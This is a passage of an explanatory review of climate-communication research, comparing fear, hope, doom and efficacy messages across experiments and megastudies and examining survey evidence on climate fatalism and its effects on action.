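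This study measured observed behaviour, which is a stronger outcome than motivation, but it was small. If half the participants read each kind of article, it had only about a 40% chance of detecting an effect of 0.29 standard deviations, and only a difference of about a third of a standard deviation or more would have been significant. Hornsey and Fielding had about as many people in each group as MacKinnon's team had altogether.

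Some researchers ask people to imagine a future instead of reading about one. In two experiments, some participants imagined a utopian society that had adapted to climate change, others imagined a dystopian one, and the rest did neither. In both, imagining utopia indirectly affected people's intentions to take collective action, through hope. In one, imagining dystopia also indirectly affected these intentions, through fear.

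An indirect effect through hope can exist even when there is no overall effect. Researchers calculate an indirect effect by multiplying two links. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that imagining utopia raises hope by 0.5 standard deviations, and that each standard deviation of hope goes with intentions 0.2 higher. The indirect effect through hope is then 0.5 × 0.2, or +0.10. But imagining utopia may also reduce worry, as good news did in Hornsey and Fielding's experiment. If worry falls by 0.4 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of worry goes with intentions 0.25 higher, the indirect effect through worry is −0.10. The two effects cancel out, and the people who imagined utopia are no readier to act than anyone else. The link between hope and intentions is also only a correlation, because the researchers assigned the exercise at random but could not assign the feeling.

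### What people say would move them

Kramer, van de Wetering and colleagues (2026), in *Youth Perspectives on the Climate Crisis*, compared a wider range of messages. In December 2023 they showed six one-sentence messages to 327 Dutch people aged 13 to 28, and after each one asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how willing they were to take action against climate change.

| Approach | What the sentence said |
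|---|---|
| Fear | If the sea rises two metres in the next century, the Netherlands will disappear under water |
| Positivity | Taking action means you can still go snorkelling later in life |
| Empowerment | Young people are the future, and together we can keep the planet liveable |
| Social norm | 81% of young people are already taking action, are you? |
| Humour | Without action, we can decorate palm trees for Christmas |
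| Information | A whole class eating Big Macs is as bad for the climate as flying |

The fear message got the highest ratings, followed by the positive and empowering ones. The social norm, humour and information messages got lower ratings. The differences between messages ranged from small to fairly large (d from 0.19 to 0.77).

The fear message offered no remedy, so on Witte's theory it should have done badly. Perhaps it did well because it was the only one that named the participants' own country. Kramer and colleagues suggest another reason, that a flood a hundred years away may not have frightened anyone very much. Because each approach was tested with only one sentence, we can't tell whether the results came from the emotional framing or from details such as the Netherlands in the fear message and snorkelling in the positive one.

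The more basic problem is that the participants rated their own willingness. Everyone saw all six messages and could compare them, and a person who has just read that her country will vanish may feel she ought to give a high score. Nobody checked whether participants did anything afterwards. *Can you picture it* (Troy et al., 2025) cites evidence that people want more positive messages, along with surveys that found people weary of climate news and curious about solutions. The same caution applies to this evidence, because a reader may sincerely prefer hopeful articles and still be moved by grim ones, or by neither.

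Even the preferences depend on how researchers ask. Kramer and colleagues also held 11 focus groups with 114 young people. Participants wanted messages to cover what was going well and what people could still do, but they also wanted to hear plainly how climate change would harm them. They disliked being told what to do, which fits Bilfinger and colleagues' finding that appeals to individuals cause more resistance than frightening content does.

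People's actions can differ from what their feelings would suggest. In the 63-country experiment, for example, the "doom and gloom" message led people to plant fewer trees but share more. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* is a better guide than ratings because the researchers compared how motivated people were after 17 different interventions, not which ones they liked. The most effective interventions, such as having people imagine a future that involved them, combined two or more psychological mechanisms and worked much better than carbon footprint information, which campaigners commonly use.

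Fear may also do harm that a measure of action misses. In the Dutch survey, young people who worried more about climate change did more for the environment (a correlation of 0.39), but the link disappeared once the researchers allowed for the participants' reasons for acting, such as enjoying it or thinking it important. Worry was still linked to low mood. The survey can't show which causes which, but campaigners who frighten young people should count low mood as a possible result, even if some also act.

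### Threat first, then solution

If hope without a threat makes people complacent and a threat without hope makes them defensive, the natural approach is to present the threat first and then offer hope. Witte's model supports this order because in it people look for a way out only once they are frightened. The communication researcher Robin Nabi calls this kind of change in feeling during a message "emotional flow."

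The evidence for moving from threat to efficacy is thinner than the sequence's popularity suggests. *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change* (Chan, Koh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 54 studies of written messages about how environmental damage affects health. Only one tested the sequence, and it found that a message in that order left readers more hopeful than other health messages did. Another study found that readers of a catastrophic health message perceived less threat. If that is right, making the threat too extreme may weaken readers' motive to read the part about efficacy.

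The review also covers readers' reactions to a climate essay. They found its closing sentences clearer and more helpful than its opening ones, and preferred the sentences on the health benefits of cutting emissions to those on the risks. That is a reason to end with solutions if one wants readers to like an essay, but it doesn't show that they do more about climate change afterwards.

In the few studies that measured people's actual climate advocacy, not just their intentions, health messages rarely helped. They did no better than no message in two studies. Compared with messages about nature, they did no better in four studies and worse in two. The one study that compared describing benefits with describing losses found no difference in actual advocacy. Only 8 of the 44 randomized trials in the review met three or more of the reviewers' five quality criteria. Trials often fell short because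 the articles left out details such as how the researchers assigned people to groups.

Experiments that change only the ending of a text come closest to testing the sequence, and their results conflict. Students in Feinberg and Willer's experiment became less sceptical when the article ended with solutions. In three later experiments by other researchers, people whose climate text ended pessimistically saw climate change as a greater risk than those whose text ended optimistically. They also agreed more strongly that their own actions influenced climate change, apparently because the text had stirred stronger emotions. The effect was stronger among conservatives than among liberals, although conservatives should be the most likely to recoil if the just-world account is right.

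A reader who feels that her actions influence the climate could be thinking of the harm she does as well as the good she could do, so a pessimistic ending may have raised her sense of guilt more than her sense of power. The experiments also didn't measure behaviour, and none of these comparisons isolates the effect of order. To test that, researchers would have to give two groups the same paragraphs, with the threat first for one group and the solution first for the other.

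### Why hope is hard to test

Suppose a survey finds that hopeful people protest more. Hope may have led them to protest, protesting may have made them hopeful, or something else, such as having friends in the movement, may have caused both.

Researchers who interviewed dozens of people at a climate march found that hope sometimes led people to march and sometimes came from marching. Some marchers were hopeful and pointed to policies that governments were adopting. Others said they had felt no hope until they arrived and saw how many people felt as they did. Still others had no hope and marched out of duty. A campaigner who studied only the hopeful marchers would overrate hope as a motive, because some of them became hopeful only after they arrived. Similarly, one of Kramer's focus group participants said, "Doing something together gives me hope."

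Studies that follow people over time give slightly better evidence of cause and effect. One found that optimism predicted later environmental behaviour, and that the behaviour predicted later optimism, though less strongly. But a lasting difference between people, such as temperament or spare time, could contribute to both optimism and behaviour.

Experiments remove that problem but have another, because messages written to produce hope usually also contain efficacy information. Climate Advocacy Lab's *Communicating hope about societal issues*, a dissertation summary for campaigners, recommends that hopeful messages boost self-efficacy, collective efficacy and response efficacy, and give reasons to think that people will try to tackle climate change and succeed. It also recommends making sure that readers already think the problem is important. If such a message gets people to sign a petition,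 they may have signed because they felt hopeful, or because they learned, perhaps without feeling much, that petitions work.

In the 2013 American survey, constructive hope predicted policy support almost as strongly after the researchers controlled for response efficacy (0.19 instead of 0.20), and they concluded that hope matters independently of efficacy. But they measured efficacy with a single statement, that one individual's actions won't make any difference. Constructive hope included the belief that the nations of the world will cooperate to reduce climate change, which is very close to collective efficacy. The survey therefore shows that confidence in humanity predicts policy support better than confidence in one's own effect does, but it can't show that the feeling of hope adds anything to that confidence.

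It may be impossible to separate hope completely from the belief that collective action can work, since someone who learns that her group can win will usually feel more hopeful. Constructive hope is easier to separate from false hope. Researchers could give everyone the same facts about the growth of solar power and change only the last line. Half of the readers would read that the world is on its way to solving climate change, and the other half that the world can solve it if enough people push for action. Both endings should leave readers hopeful, and the researchers could then count how many in each group signed a petition.

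## What happened when many climate messages were tested side by side?

Experiments on fear and hope disagree partly because each team chose its own participants, texts and measure of success. Hornsey and Fielding measured motivation after people read a report on emissions. Kramer and colleagues asked young Dutch people how willing they were to act after reading a single sentence. If one message raised motivation by 0.2 standard deviations and another raised willingness by 0.4, a campaigner couldn't tell which to use, because the second team might have recruited keener people or asked an easier question.

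A megastudy removes those differences. Researchers randomly assign thousands of people to one of many messages or to a single control group, then ask everyone the same questions. Any gap between the answers of two message groups must then come from the messages or from chance.

Chance can still distort the results. With 17 messages and four outcomes, there are 68 comparisons with the control group, and about three would look significant even if no message had any effect. The winning message has usually been a little lucky, so its measured effect tends to be too large. If the control group happens to contain unusually keen people, every message looks weaker than it is, but the ranking stays the same.

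A megastudy also compares messages that differ in several ways at once, because different teams write them. One may be a short paragraph and another a five-minute writing exercise. A campaigner can learn from the results which message did best, but often not why. This affects the best-known result about doom.

### The doom message in 63 countries

For *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, an international team invited colleagues to propose messages, received 36 and tested 11. Between July 2022 and July 2023, 83,927 people completed the survey. The team analysed responses from the 59,440 who passed two attention checks and got a practice task right. The control group read a passage from Dickens's *Great Expectations*.

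| Outcome | What participants did | Most effective message | Gain over control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Rated four statements about climate change from 0 to 100 | Examples of recent disasters in their own region | 2.3 points |
| Policy support | Rated nine policies from 0 to 100 | Writing a letter for a child to read in about 2055 | 2.6 points |
| Sharing | Said whether they would post a climate tip on social media | Doom and gloom | 12.1 percentage points |
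| Effort | Searched up to eight pages of numbers, each page paying for one real tree | None | None |

The doom message began and ended by asking participants how hopeful, scared, angry or helpless climate change made them feel. In between, they read an illustrated text which said that climate change was moving much faster than scientists had thought, and that anyone who worried mainly about polar bears, glaciers and rising seas was "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". Much of the wording closely follows the opening of "The Uninhabitable Earth", so the team tested a message very close to the article that Mann and colleagues objected to in 2017. The published extract doesn't offer a remedy or tell readers that it is too late.

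The 12.1-point gain in sharing is by far the largest effect in the experiment, and the team estimates a 94% probability that the true figure is between 9.8 and 14.6. People agreed to share a tip that eating no meat or dairy at two meals a day could cut food emissions by 60%. A frightening text therefore made them more willing to share practical advice, at least when they only had to say yes. The 12.1-point figure excludes the third of participants who don't use social media.

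On average, the doom message didn't clearly change belief or policy support. But it lowered policy support among people whose belief was between 0 and about 65 on the 100-point scale, a group that includes many who were unsure as well as sceptics. The team didn't ask people what they believed before showing them a message and instead estimated it from their later answers, so this split is less reliable than one between groups sorted in advance.

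### Why did people plant fewer trees?

People who read the doom message completed fewer pages of the tree-planting task than the control group. Three other messages also reduced tree planting, and two of them were not frightening. These were a flier inviting people to work together on climate change and the letter to a child, in which people described what they were doing to protect the planet. Commentators often attribute the doom message's effect to despair, since people who think climate change is unstoppable may see little point in planting a tree. The researchers consider that explanation too, but it may not account for the effects of the flier and the letter.

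These messages all took a long time to complete. The flier came with 15 questions, and the letter took up to three minutes to write, while the control group could move on from a Dickens passage after ten seconds. The tree task was tedious, always came last, and let people stop after any page without penalty. The researchers found that the messages that took longest were the ones that reduced tree planting, and they suggest that people had limited time for the survey.

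Suppose (the numbers are invented) that readers complete 0.1 fewer pages for each extra minute a text takes, and that the doom message takes four minutes longer than the Dickens passage. Readers of the doom message would then complete 0.4 fewer pages even if its content had no effect on them. If they actually completed 0.5 fewer, despair could explain only the remaining 0.1.

After the researchers adjusted for time in this way, some messages still reduced tree planting, while five others now increased it. One of the five was a short statement that 99% of climate scientists agree, and another was a patriotic appeal to protect the country's way of life. The paper's main text doesn't list the messages that still reduced planting, so it's unclear whether the doom message was one of them.

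The adjustment is not wholly reliable either. The researchers assigned the messages at random, but people chose how long to spend on them. Those who spent longer may also be more conscientious and more willing to search for numbers afterwards. The researchers call the analysis exploratory.

*A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) later measured survey fatigue more directly by offering Americans a series of climate actions in random order. In the supplement, Goldwert and Vlasceanu report that engagement with an action was 8.8 percentage points lower on the eighth page than on the first. The decline was steeper for costly actions, such as donating. Writing also seems to have tired people. About 30% of those who had just written to a child then wrote to a politician in favour of climate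 action, compared with about 34% of the control group.

Two other explanations are harder to rule out. People who had agreed to share a tip may have felt they had done their part. In every group, people willing to share did plant more trees than those who weren't, but that may only mean that keen people do both. The doom message may also have caused despair as well as fatigue. To test these explanations, researchers would have to give the control group an equally long text or offer the tree task first.

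Saying that doom "backfired" on tree planting is therefore too strong. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* calls the drop in tree planting a "robust backfire effect" but does not mention time. "Backfired" better describes the drop in policy support among less convinced people. Fatigue is a less likely explanation for that drop, because rating nine policies takes little effort and the order of the first three outcomes was random.

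### What increased advocacy in the United States

Goldwert and colleagues tested how climate messages affected public action. They analysed data from 31,324 US residents, about 1,740 in each of 18 groups. Seventeen groups received a message, and the control group watched a four-minute video on tying knots so that they, too, spent some time on the survey before the questions began. Participants could then sign up for climate newsletters, share a United Nations video, sign a petition, write a letter that the researchers delivered to their representative, or donate money that the researchers provided. They also rated their commitment to other actions, such as joining a march, moving their money out of banks that finance fossil fuels, or eating less beef.

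The researchers combined these actions into scores from 0 to 100. Public advocacy covered newsletters, sharing, conversations and marches. Political advocacy covered the petition, the letter and support for climate-friendly politicians. Financial advocacy covered donations and moving money. The table shows how many points four of the messages added to each score. An asterisk marks a change that was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

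| Message | Public | Political | Financial | Private habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective efficacy and emotional benefits | +10 | +6 | +6 | +5 |
| Purity and sanctity | +8 | +5 | +6 | +4* |
| More and more Americans are angry | +6 | +4 | +3* | +1* |
| Americans share the guilt for emissions | +2* | 0* | +2* | +1* |

The top-ranked message raised the public advocacy score from 32 to 42 (d = 0.30). Participants learned how the Sunrise Movement, an American youth climate group, helped pass climate legislation, and that marches and letters to politicians can work. They recalled or imagined making friends through climate action, then read that taking part would make them happier. The researchers later tested the two halves separately, and neither did as well as the combination.

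This result fits the research on protest, because people who believe that a group can win have a reason to join it. But some of the gain may have come from participants giving the answer they had just learned. They heard that sharing a video, writing to an official, donating and marching were effective, and saw "Wrong!" on the screen if they had doubted it. The researchers then offered them those same four actions. The gain was smaller for writing to a politician, which took real effort. About 38% of people who saw this message wrote a letter in favour of climate action, compared with 34% of the control group.

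The purity message described America's landscapes as sacred and showed how pollution and warming were spoiling them, with examples such as burning sequoias and smog over the Great Smoky Mountains. It asked people how disgusted they felt and how sinful it would be to lose such places. Although it focused on loss and urged people to act "before it is too late", it did nearly as well as the cheerful message. It also increased donations the most, by about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 10.

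Among Democrats, the collective efficacy message increased public advocacy (+9 points) and political advocacy (+4) the most, and the letter to a child increased financial advocacy the most (+7). Among Republicans, most messages had little effect, but the purity message increased financial advocacy by 7 points. The researchers note that American conservatives value purity and sanctity more than liberals do. Neither the guilt message nor the one listing the economic and health benefits of climate action improved any score in the full sample.

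The gains may be somewhat too large because people dropped out at different rates. Only 61% of the control group answered all the questions about action, compared with 73% of the collective efficacy group. The knot video may have bored people into leaving, and those who stayed may have differed from those who left. When the researchers analysed only people who finished the survey, and adjusted for age, party and similar differences, the collective efficacy message added 7 points to public advocacy and 3 to political advocacy. Its gains held up in a stricter check, as did those from the purity message and from a quiz on what climate change costs households. Others became too small to distinguish from zero.

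### Imagining a bad future

The third megastudy, *Behavioral interventions*, tested 17 messages on 7,624 Americans. It grouped them by what they were meant to change: how relevant climate change felt, how much people thought about the future, or whether they believed that action works (response efficacy). The most informative comparison was between four versions of one exercise. Participants imagined either a bad future that climate change could cause but action could prevent, or a good future that climate action brought about. In each case, some imagined living through it themselves and others imagined it happening to a fictional character.

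Asking people to imagine a bad future for themselves strengthened their intentions to act more than any other message in the experiment. They became more willing to change private habits and to join in collective action, such as volunteering or contacting politicians. The message also increased their fear, anger and sense of risk. Asking people to imagine a bad future for a fictional character strengthened intentions too, but by less. Neither of the messages about good futures strengthened intentions significantly.

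Mann, who wrote in 2017 that "fear does not motivate", is a co-author of the study. The result doesn't contradict him outright, because the exercise raised anger as well as fear and described a future that people could still prevent. It is evidence against the idea that a climate message has to feel good to motivate people. But the researchers compared each version with the control group, and a significant gain for one version but not for another doesn't prove that the first works better.

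People who imagined the bad future were no more willing to share climate news or petitions than the control group, and they rated the impact of climate actions no higher. People's willingness to share a headline rose most, by 16%, when they wrote a comment on why it mattered to someone they knew. In the 63-country experiment, the doom text had increased sharing but not effort. A message's effect on sharing may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on people's intention to act, and vice versa.

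The study departs from the megastudy design by comparing three messages tested in June 2024 with a control group recruited that February, when most of the other groups were also recruited. One of the three was the letter to a child, which came second for intentions. People in June may have been keener than people in February, perhaps because of the weather or the news, and random assignment can't rule this out.

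### The frightening messages compared

The table below lists the messages that stressed danger in the three experiments. The figures for Goldwert and colleagues are points on their scores, and asterisks again mark changes that were not significant after correction.

| Experiment | Frightening message | Remedy offered? | Sharing or public advocacy | Policy or politics | Other action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
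| 63 countries | Doom and gloom text | None in the published extract | +12.1 percentage points | No clear change on average, lower among the less convinced | Fewer pages of the tree task |
| 63 countries | Recent disasters nearby | None | Higher | Higher among people with moderate to high belief | Fewer pages of the tree task |
| Goldwert and colleagues | Unjust harm to children, the old and the poor | Collective action and innovation | +6 | +4 | +4 financial, +1* habits |
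| Goldwert and colleagues | Climate change as a threat to health | A call to act | +5 | +2* | +4* financial, +5 habits |
| Goldwert and colleagues | Quiz on costs to households | A list of effective actions | +7 | +5 | +4 financial, +6 habits |
| *Behavioral interventions* | Imagining one's own bad future | The future is preventable | No significant rise | Stronger intentions for collective action | Largest rise in intentions overall |
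| *Behavioral interventions* | Imagining a character's bad future | The future is preventable | No significant rise | Not given separately | Smaller rise in intentions |

The table gives only limited support to Witte's model. The two messages without a remedy reduced effort, and the five with one increased something that people did or intended to do. However, both messages without a remedy come from the 63-country experiment, where they were among the messages that took longest and the tiring tree task came last, so fatigue may have contributed to the drop in effort. Most of the contrast in the table is between experiments, which measured different things and did not share a control group.

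Feinberg and Willer argued in 2011 that dire warnings threaten people's belief in a just world. With a colleague, they later wrote the message about unjust harm to test their solution to this problem. Participants explained why the world should be fair, saw how climate change would hurt people who had done least to cause it, and then learned that collective action could prevent this. The message worked fairly well, but no group saw the unjust harm without the remedy, so the experiment can't show that the remedy made the difference. The other two experiments also didn't test the same threat both with and without a remedy.

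The letter to a child was the only message in all three experiments, and its results varied. It increased policy support more than any other message in the 63-country experiment, but two years later the American version did not significantly increase political advocacy, a similar outcome. The American version did raise financial advocacy by 6 points, and the letter came second for intentions in *Behavioral interventions*. Given this variation, campaigners shouldn't read too much into the exact ranking of any message in the table.

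Even experts are poor at predicting how messages will rank. In an exercise linked to the 63-country experiment, academics predicted the messages' effects on Americans' beliefs and policy support better than the general public did. But neither group's predictions about tree planting were accurate compared with simple rules, such as assuming that no message would have any effect.

### One sitting at a screen

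Like most of the health experiments, all three megastudies showed people a message once and questioned them soon afterwards. These studies can't show whether people who see frightening climate stories for years get used to them, become exhausted or become more committed.

Goldwert and colleagues invited participants back two weeks later to see whether the effects lasted, and about a quarter returned. They found no differences between the control group and any other group, and they warn that the sample was too small to detect lasting effects. It was too small to detect modest ones, but with about 450 people per group, it would almost certainly have revealed a gain as large as the original 0.30, so the best message had probably lost much of its effect, unless the people who came back were unusual. They were younger, with an average age of 39 instead of 48.

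The participants were also easier to reach than the public. Most came from online panels that pay people to complete surveys. The analysis of the 63-country survey excluded nearly 30% of those who completed it because they failed attention checks, although inattentive people make up much of a campaigner's audience. *Behavioral interventions* excluded people who doubted that humans cause climate change, and its sample leaned liberal.

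Most participants in the 63-country experiment were already convinced, with average belief at 85.7 out of 100 and average policy support at 72.2. A frightening message has little room to raise scores like these, so a small average effect on belief doesn't show that such messages fail with undecided people.

Many of the experiments' measures relied on what people said they had done or would do. In the American control group, 73% said they were likely to commit to moving their money away from banks that finance fossil fuels, but only 19% reported signing a petition and 22% signing up for a newsletter. *Behavioral interventions* measured only intentions. The strongest evidence comes from the tree task, the donations and the letters to politicians, which required people to give up time or money.

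None of the three experiments recorded whether anyone protested. The nearest measure is how committed the Americans said they were to joining a climate march, which averaged 38 out of 100 in the control group. According to the supplement by Goldwert and Vlasceanu, the collective efficacy message raised this average by 8 points, the purity message by 6 and the health threat by 4. The message about unjust harm and the quiz on household costs had both increased public advocacy overall, but the message raised commitment to marching by 2 points and the quiz by 1, and neither gain was statistically significant.

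## Do people who think it is too late stop acting?

None of the three megastudies measured, as a main outcome, whether a message left people thinking it was too late to act, though this is the effect that critics of doom messages fear most. The climate scientist Michael Mann made the best-known case against doomism in his book *The New Climate War* (2021). *Navigating the climate change minefield* (2024), an experiment on metaphors, quotes his claim that doomism "arguably poses a greater threat to climate action than outright denial". He argues, as in the 2017 op-ed, that people who think nothing can be done have no reason to try. Stuart (2025), in *I have no future*, adds that despair harms people's mental health and makes social change less likely.

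Their case has three premises:

1. Doom messages make people fatalistic, meaning that they come to believe it is too late.
2. Fatalistic people do less about climate change than they otherwise would.
3. Fossil fuel companies gain when people do less.

If all three are true, doom messages help fossil fuel companies, and people who want emissions to fall should stop sending them. But if doom messages rarely create fatalists, or if fatalists would have done no more anyway, the companies gain little or nothing. The harm also depends on how many fatalists there are.

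### How many people are fatalists?

Surveys that ask people directly whether it is too late give little support to the "alarming rise" in doomism described in *Rejecting Climate Doomism* (Stuart, 2026), or to the claim in the metaphor study that doomism is now more common than scepticism in the United States.

Ross (2025), in *Are Canadians Climate Doomers?*, surveyed 1,431 Canadians shortly after David Suzuki, one of the country's best-known environmentalists, said in an interview that the fight against climate change was lost. Only 11% to 12% were doomers, meaning they believed climate action no longer matters, but respondents guessed that 42% of Canadians were.

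American figures are similar and show no rise. In *Climate Change in the American Mind, April 2022* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2022), 17% of Americans agreed that "it's already too late to do anything about global warming". The same survey series found 14% in December 2022 and 13% in autumn 2023. About 60% disagreed each time, and 60% disagreed in spring 2025. An earlier survey in the series, reported in NOVA Next's *A Record Number of Americans Understand That Global Warming Is Happening*, found that 86% did not think it was too late.

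Much higher figures circulate, but most come from surveys that asked different questions. Ritchie cites a 2021 survey of young people in ten countries by Caroline Hickman and colleagues, and blogTO's *Nearly half of young Canadians think humanity is totally doomed* (2023) reports a similar survey of 1,000 Canadians. Ipsos' *Earth Day 2026* (2026) covers adults in 31 countries. *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,524 American adults. *Misperceptions, Climate Change, and Policy Support* (Bilén, Sundemo and colleagues, 2026) cites an international study that asked about extinction.

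| Who answered | What they believed | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian adults | Climate action no longer matters | 11–12% | Ross |
| American adults, 2023 | It is already too late to do anything | 13% | George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication |
| Adults in 31 countries | Climate change is already beyond control | 25% | Ipsos |
| Canadians aged 16 to 25 | Humanity is doomed | 48% | blogTO |
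| People aged 16 to 25 in ten countries | Humanity is doomed | 56% | Hickman and colleagues |
| American adults, 2026 | Countries will not do enough to avoid the worst effects | About 60% | Kennedy and Pula |
| People in high-income countries | Climate change will probably cause human extinction if nothing is done | About 60% | Bilén and colleagues |

The last two rows don't measure fatalism. Someone who expects extinction "if nothing is done" may think that a great deal can be done. Someone who predicts that governments will fail may be angry with them because she thinks they could succeed. Among Democrats, the share who expect countries to fall short rose from 51% in 2022 to 69% in 2026, and over roughly the same period the share who think the federal government does too little about climate change rose from 80% to 87%. The Trump administration's climate policies probably explain both changes,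 but Democrats have clearly not stopped wanting action.

Age may account for part of the gap between the two Canadian surveys, since Ross surveyed adults of all ages. Question wording probably accounts for more, because a young person can call humanity doomed without having a view on whether a carbon tax would help.

Fatalism could be growing in some countries. Swissinfo (2026) reports that a growing share of people in Switzerland think it is too late to act, unlike in neighbouring countries. The Swiss part of the Ipsos survey had 500 respondents, so a change of a few points could be due to chance.

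Whether doomism is more common than scepticism also depends on what counts as scepticism. In Pew's 2026 survey, 12% of Americans said there was no solid evidence of warming, close to the 13% who in 2023 thought it was too late. Another 22% thought the warming was mostly natural. If this second group also counts as sceptics, sceptics outnumber fatalists by more than two to one.

The Canadians' guess of 42% may matter more than the true figure. People who believe nearly half the country has given up have less reason to think a campaign can win. Stuart recommends telling people that support for climate action is wider than they think. But nobody has shown that correcting the guess would get more people to act, and in the German strike experiment, people who raised their estimate of turnout became less likely to go.

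### Do doom messages create fatalists?

The idea that people stop acting when they think it is too late is older than the word "doomism". A researcher told Climate Central (2015) that "perceived threat without efficacy of response is usually a recipe for disengagement or fatalism". The same article cites a study that found most American evening news reports on the impacts of climate change didn't mention solutions. If warnings without solutions reliably made people fatalistic, one would expect years of such reports to have produced more fatalists than the American surveys find. But many people don't watch the evening news, and nobody knows how many fatalists there would be if the reports had been different.

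In *Framing the climate crisis*, Merry and Mattingly (2024) used software to look for dread and fatalism in how journalists and interest groups described the reports that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published from 2013 to 2022. Although the IPCC's findings became more dire, the tone and content of news stories and environmental groups' statements changed little. Merry and Mattingly think the political system was under-reacting to new information.

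Their result makes it hard to blame a recent surge of fatalism on this kind of coverage, which didn't become much gloomier. But they studied texts, not readers, so they can't say whether a steady level of gloom makes people fatalistic over time. They also left out ordinary people's social media posts, where the tone may be different. In *The IPCC in the hybrid public sphere*, Wetts, Painter and Loy compared 66 British and American news articles about the IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions with the 56 most shared posts about it on Facebook and Twitter. The journalists concentrated on solutions, and the response on social media was much less optimistic, according to Keating (2025) in *Media response to 2022 IPCC report suggests shift to ‘solutions-based reporting’*.

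Ross found that doomers were more common among heavy users of social media, and that up to 37% of people on the network Bluesky were doomers. Gloomy posts may have made them doomers, or people who had already lost hope may have gone looking for others who felt the same. We can't tell which from the survey. The Bluesky figure also probably comes from few people. If 100 of the 1,431 respondents used Bluesky, the margin of error would be about 9 points either way.

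Suzuki's interview is the closest thing to a real-world test of a single doom message. About 18% of respondents remembered the headline that it was too late. Of those, 54% had discussed it with people they knew, and the most common reactions were frustration, helplessness and anxiety. The response was strong, but at least a third of those who remembered the headline did not agree with it, since no more than 12% of all respondents were doomers. Ross has no survey from before the interview, so we can't tell whether it created any doomers.

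Experiments could answer the question, but few have measured fatalism. BIV's *Does 'doom-and-gloom' climate news motivate or paralyze you?* describes an experiment that showed people only negative climate headlines for seven days in a row, which is closer to real life than a single message. The headlines made participants more afraid but also got them thinking about what society could do. *Wired to fail?*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a randomized experiment in which some people read that evolution left humans unable to deal with distant threats, and others about successful climate campaigns. The researchers planned to measure fatalism afterwards, but their summary gives no results.

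### Do fatalists do less?

The best evidence that they do comes from *Unstoppable climate change?* (Mayer and Smith, 2019), which used two international surveys with more than 50,000 respondents in 48 countries. People who saw climate change as a danger were more likely to have changed their behaviour and to be willing to pay to address it, while people who thought it was unstoppable were less likely to do either. Similarly, in the 2013 American survey, people who thought it was too late supported climate policy less and were less inclined to take political action.

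Mayer and Smith say that fatalism "reduces" people's response, but they surveyed each person only once. Fatalism may well lead people to do less. But someone who doesn't want to pay more for petrol may also become fatalistic because it is comforting to think that paying would be useless. Something else, such as distrust of government, could cause both the fatalism and the reluctance, since a person who distrusts politicians may doubt that they will stop the warming and refuse to give them money.

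It matters to campaigners whether fatalism causes inaction or only excuses it. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 130 people in every 1,000 are fatalists, and that 20% of them take some climate action, compared with 40% of everyone else. Persuading all 130 that it is not too late would add 26 active people, or 2.6% of the population, if fatalism fully explains the gap, and none if it is only an excuse. The gain is modest even in the first case, because few people are fatalists.

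People's own explanations don't settle whether believing it is too late stops them from acting. The metaphor study cites research in which more people opposed climate action because of doomist beliefs than because of scepticism. But people may tell pollsters "it's too late" because it sounds more respectable than "I don't want to pay". The study's summary states that doomism produces inaction, but its introduction acknowledges that there is "more work to be done" to show that reducing doomism would get people to act. Ross also calls for research on this.

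An American trial may help answer this question. Bilén, Sundemo and Löfgren (2025), in *Climate Doom and Policy Support*, registered a plan to survey 10,000 people. Some receive the IPCC's projections of climate impacts, others receive those projections with forecasts of economic and population growth, and control groups receive neither. The outcomes include support for policies, approval of protests and whether participants keep a cash bonus or spend it on cutting emissions.

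The trial has no conclusive results yet. The researchers collected responses in November and December 2025. In February 2026 they presented "very preliminary" findings from about 6,000 respondents, which did not include an estimate of the information's effect. The trial's registered end date is January 2027.

The researchers expect that people who learn about both climate impacts and growth will become more supportive of moderate measures, such as labelling, and less supportive of drastic ones, such as banning fossil fuels. They suspect that expecting a collapse makes some people want more drastic action, whereas Mann's argument implies that such people will give up. The researchers say that either is possible and that little is known about people who expect a collapse.

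They also use "doomer" differently from Ross, to mean someone who thinks the IPCC's projections imply worse climate impacts and a much poorer or smaller world population by 2100. The IPCC's middle-of-the-road scenario has more people with higher incomes. A doomer in this sense could still think that cutting emissions would prevent the worst, so the trial won't test Mann's claim about people who have lost all hope.

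### Fear and dread

Fear and hopelessness often occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them affects what people do. A British analysis from 2026 tried to separate them using data from 418 people in the 63-country experiment, who rated how strongly they felt each of ten emotions at that moment, from 0 to 100.

Support for climate policy was 0.20 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation of fear people felt and 0.24 lower for each standard deviation of dread. Each estimate controls for gender and the other nine emotions. Neither fear nor dread predicted belief in climate change or how many pages of the tree-planting task people completed.

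The researchers suggest that dread is fear at its most intense. That would mean moderate fear helps and extreme fear hurts, as in the old curvilinear model, which most meta-analyses have failed to support. Dread may instead include a sense, absent from fear, that the harm is coming whatever anyone does. If so, the result fits Mann's argument better than it fits the curvilinear model. The researchers didn't ask participants what they meant by "fear" or "dread".

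The researchers conclude from this that messages should raise fear while avoiding dread, which would be hard to do. Someone whose fear and dread are both one standard deviation above average would be expected to have policy support only about 0.04 standard deviations below average. A frightening message that raised both emotions by the same amount would therefore have almost no effect on support, even if the emotions caused the changes in support.

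Fear and dread may not have influenced participants' responses. Participants rated their emotions at the end of the survey, after rating the policies, and they reported how they felt in general, not about the climate. The researchers also tested ten emotions against three outcomes. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results in 30 tests, and they found three. The third linked anger to the tree task, which the emotions as a group did not predict. The contrast between fear and dread is worth testing in a proper experiment, but campaigners shouldn't rely on it yet.

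### Do fossil fuel companies gain?

Oil, gas and coal companies benefit when governments delay climate policy, and some people with a stake in delay work to bring it about. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Climate Obstruction* describes a network of powerful Canadian interests behind climate disinformation. It tested five arguments for delay, including the charge that climate advocates are hypocrites, and all five resonated widely with Canadians.

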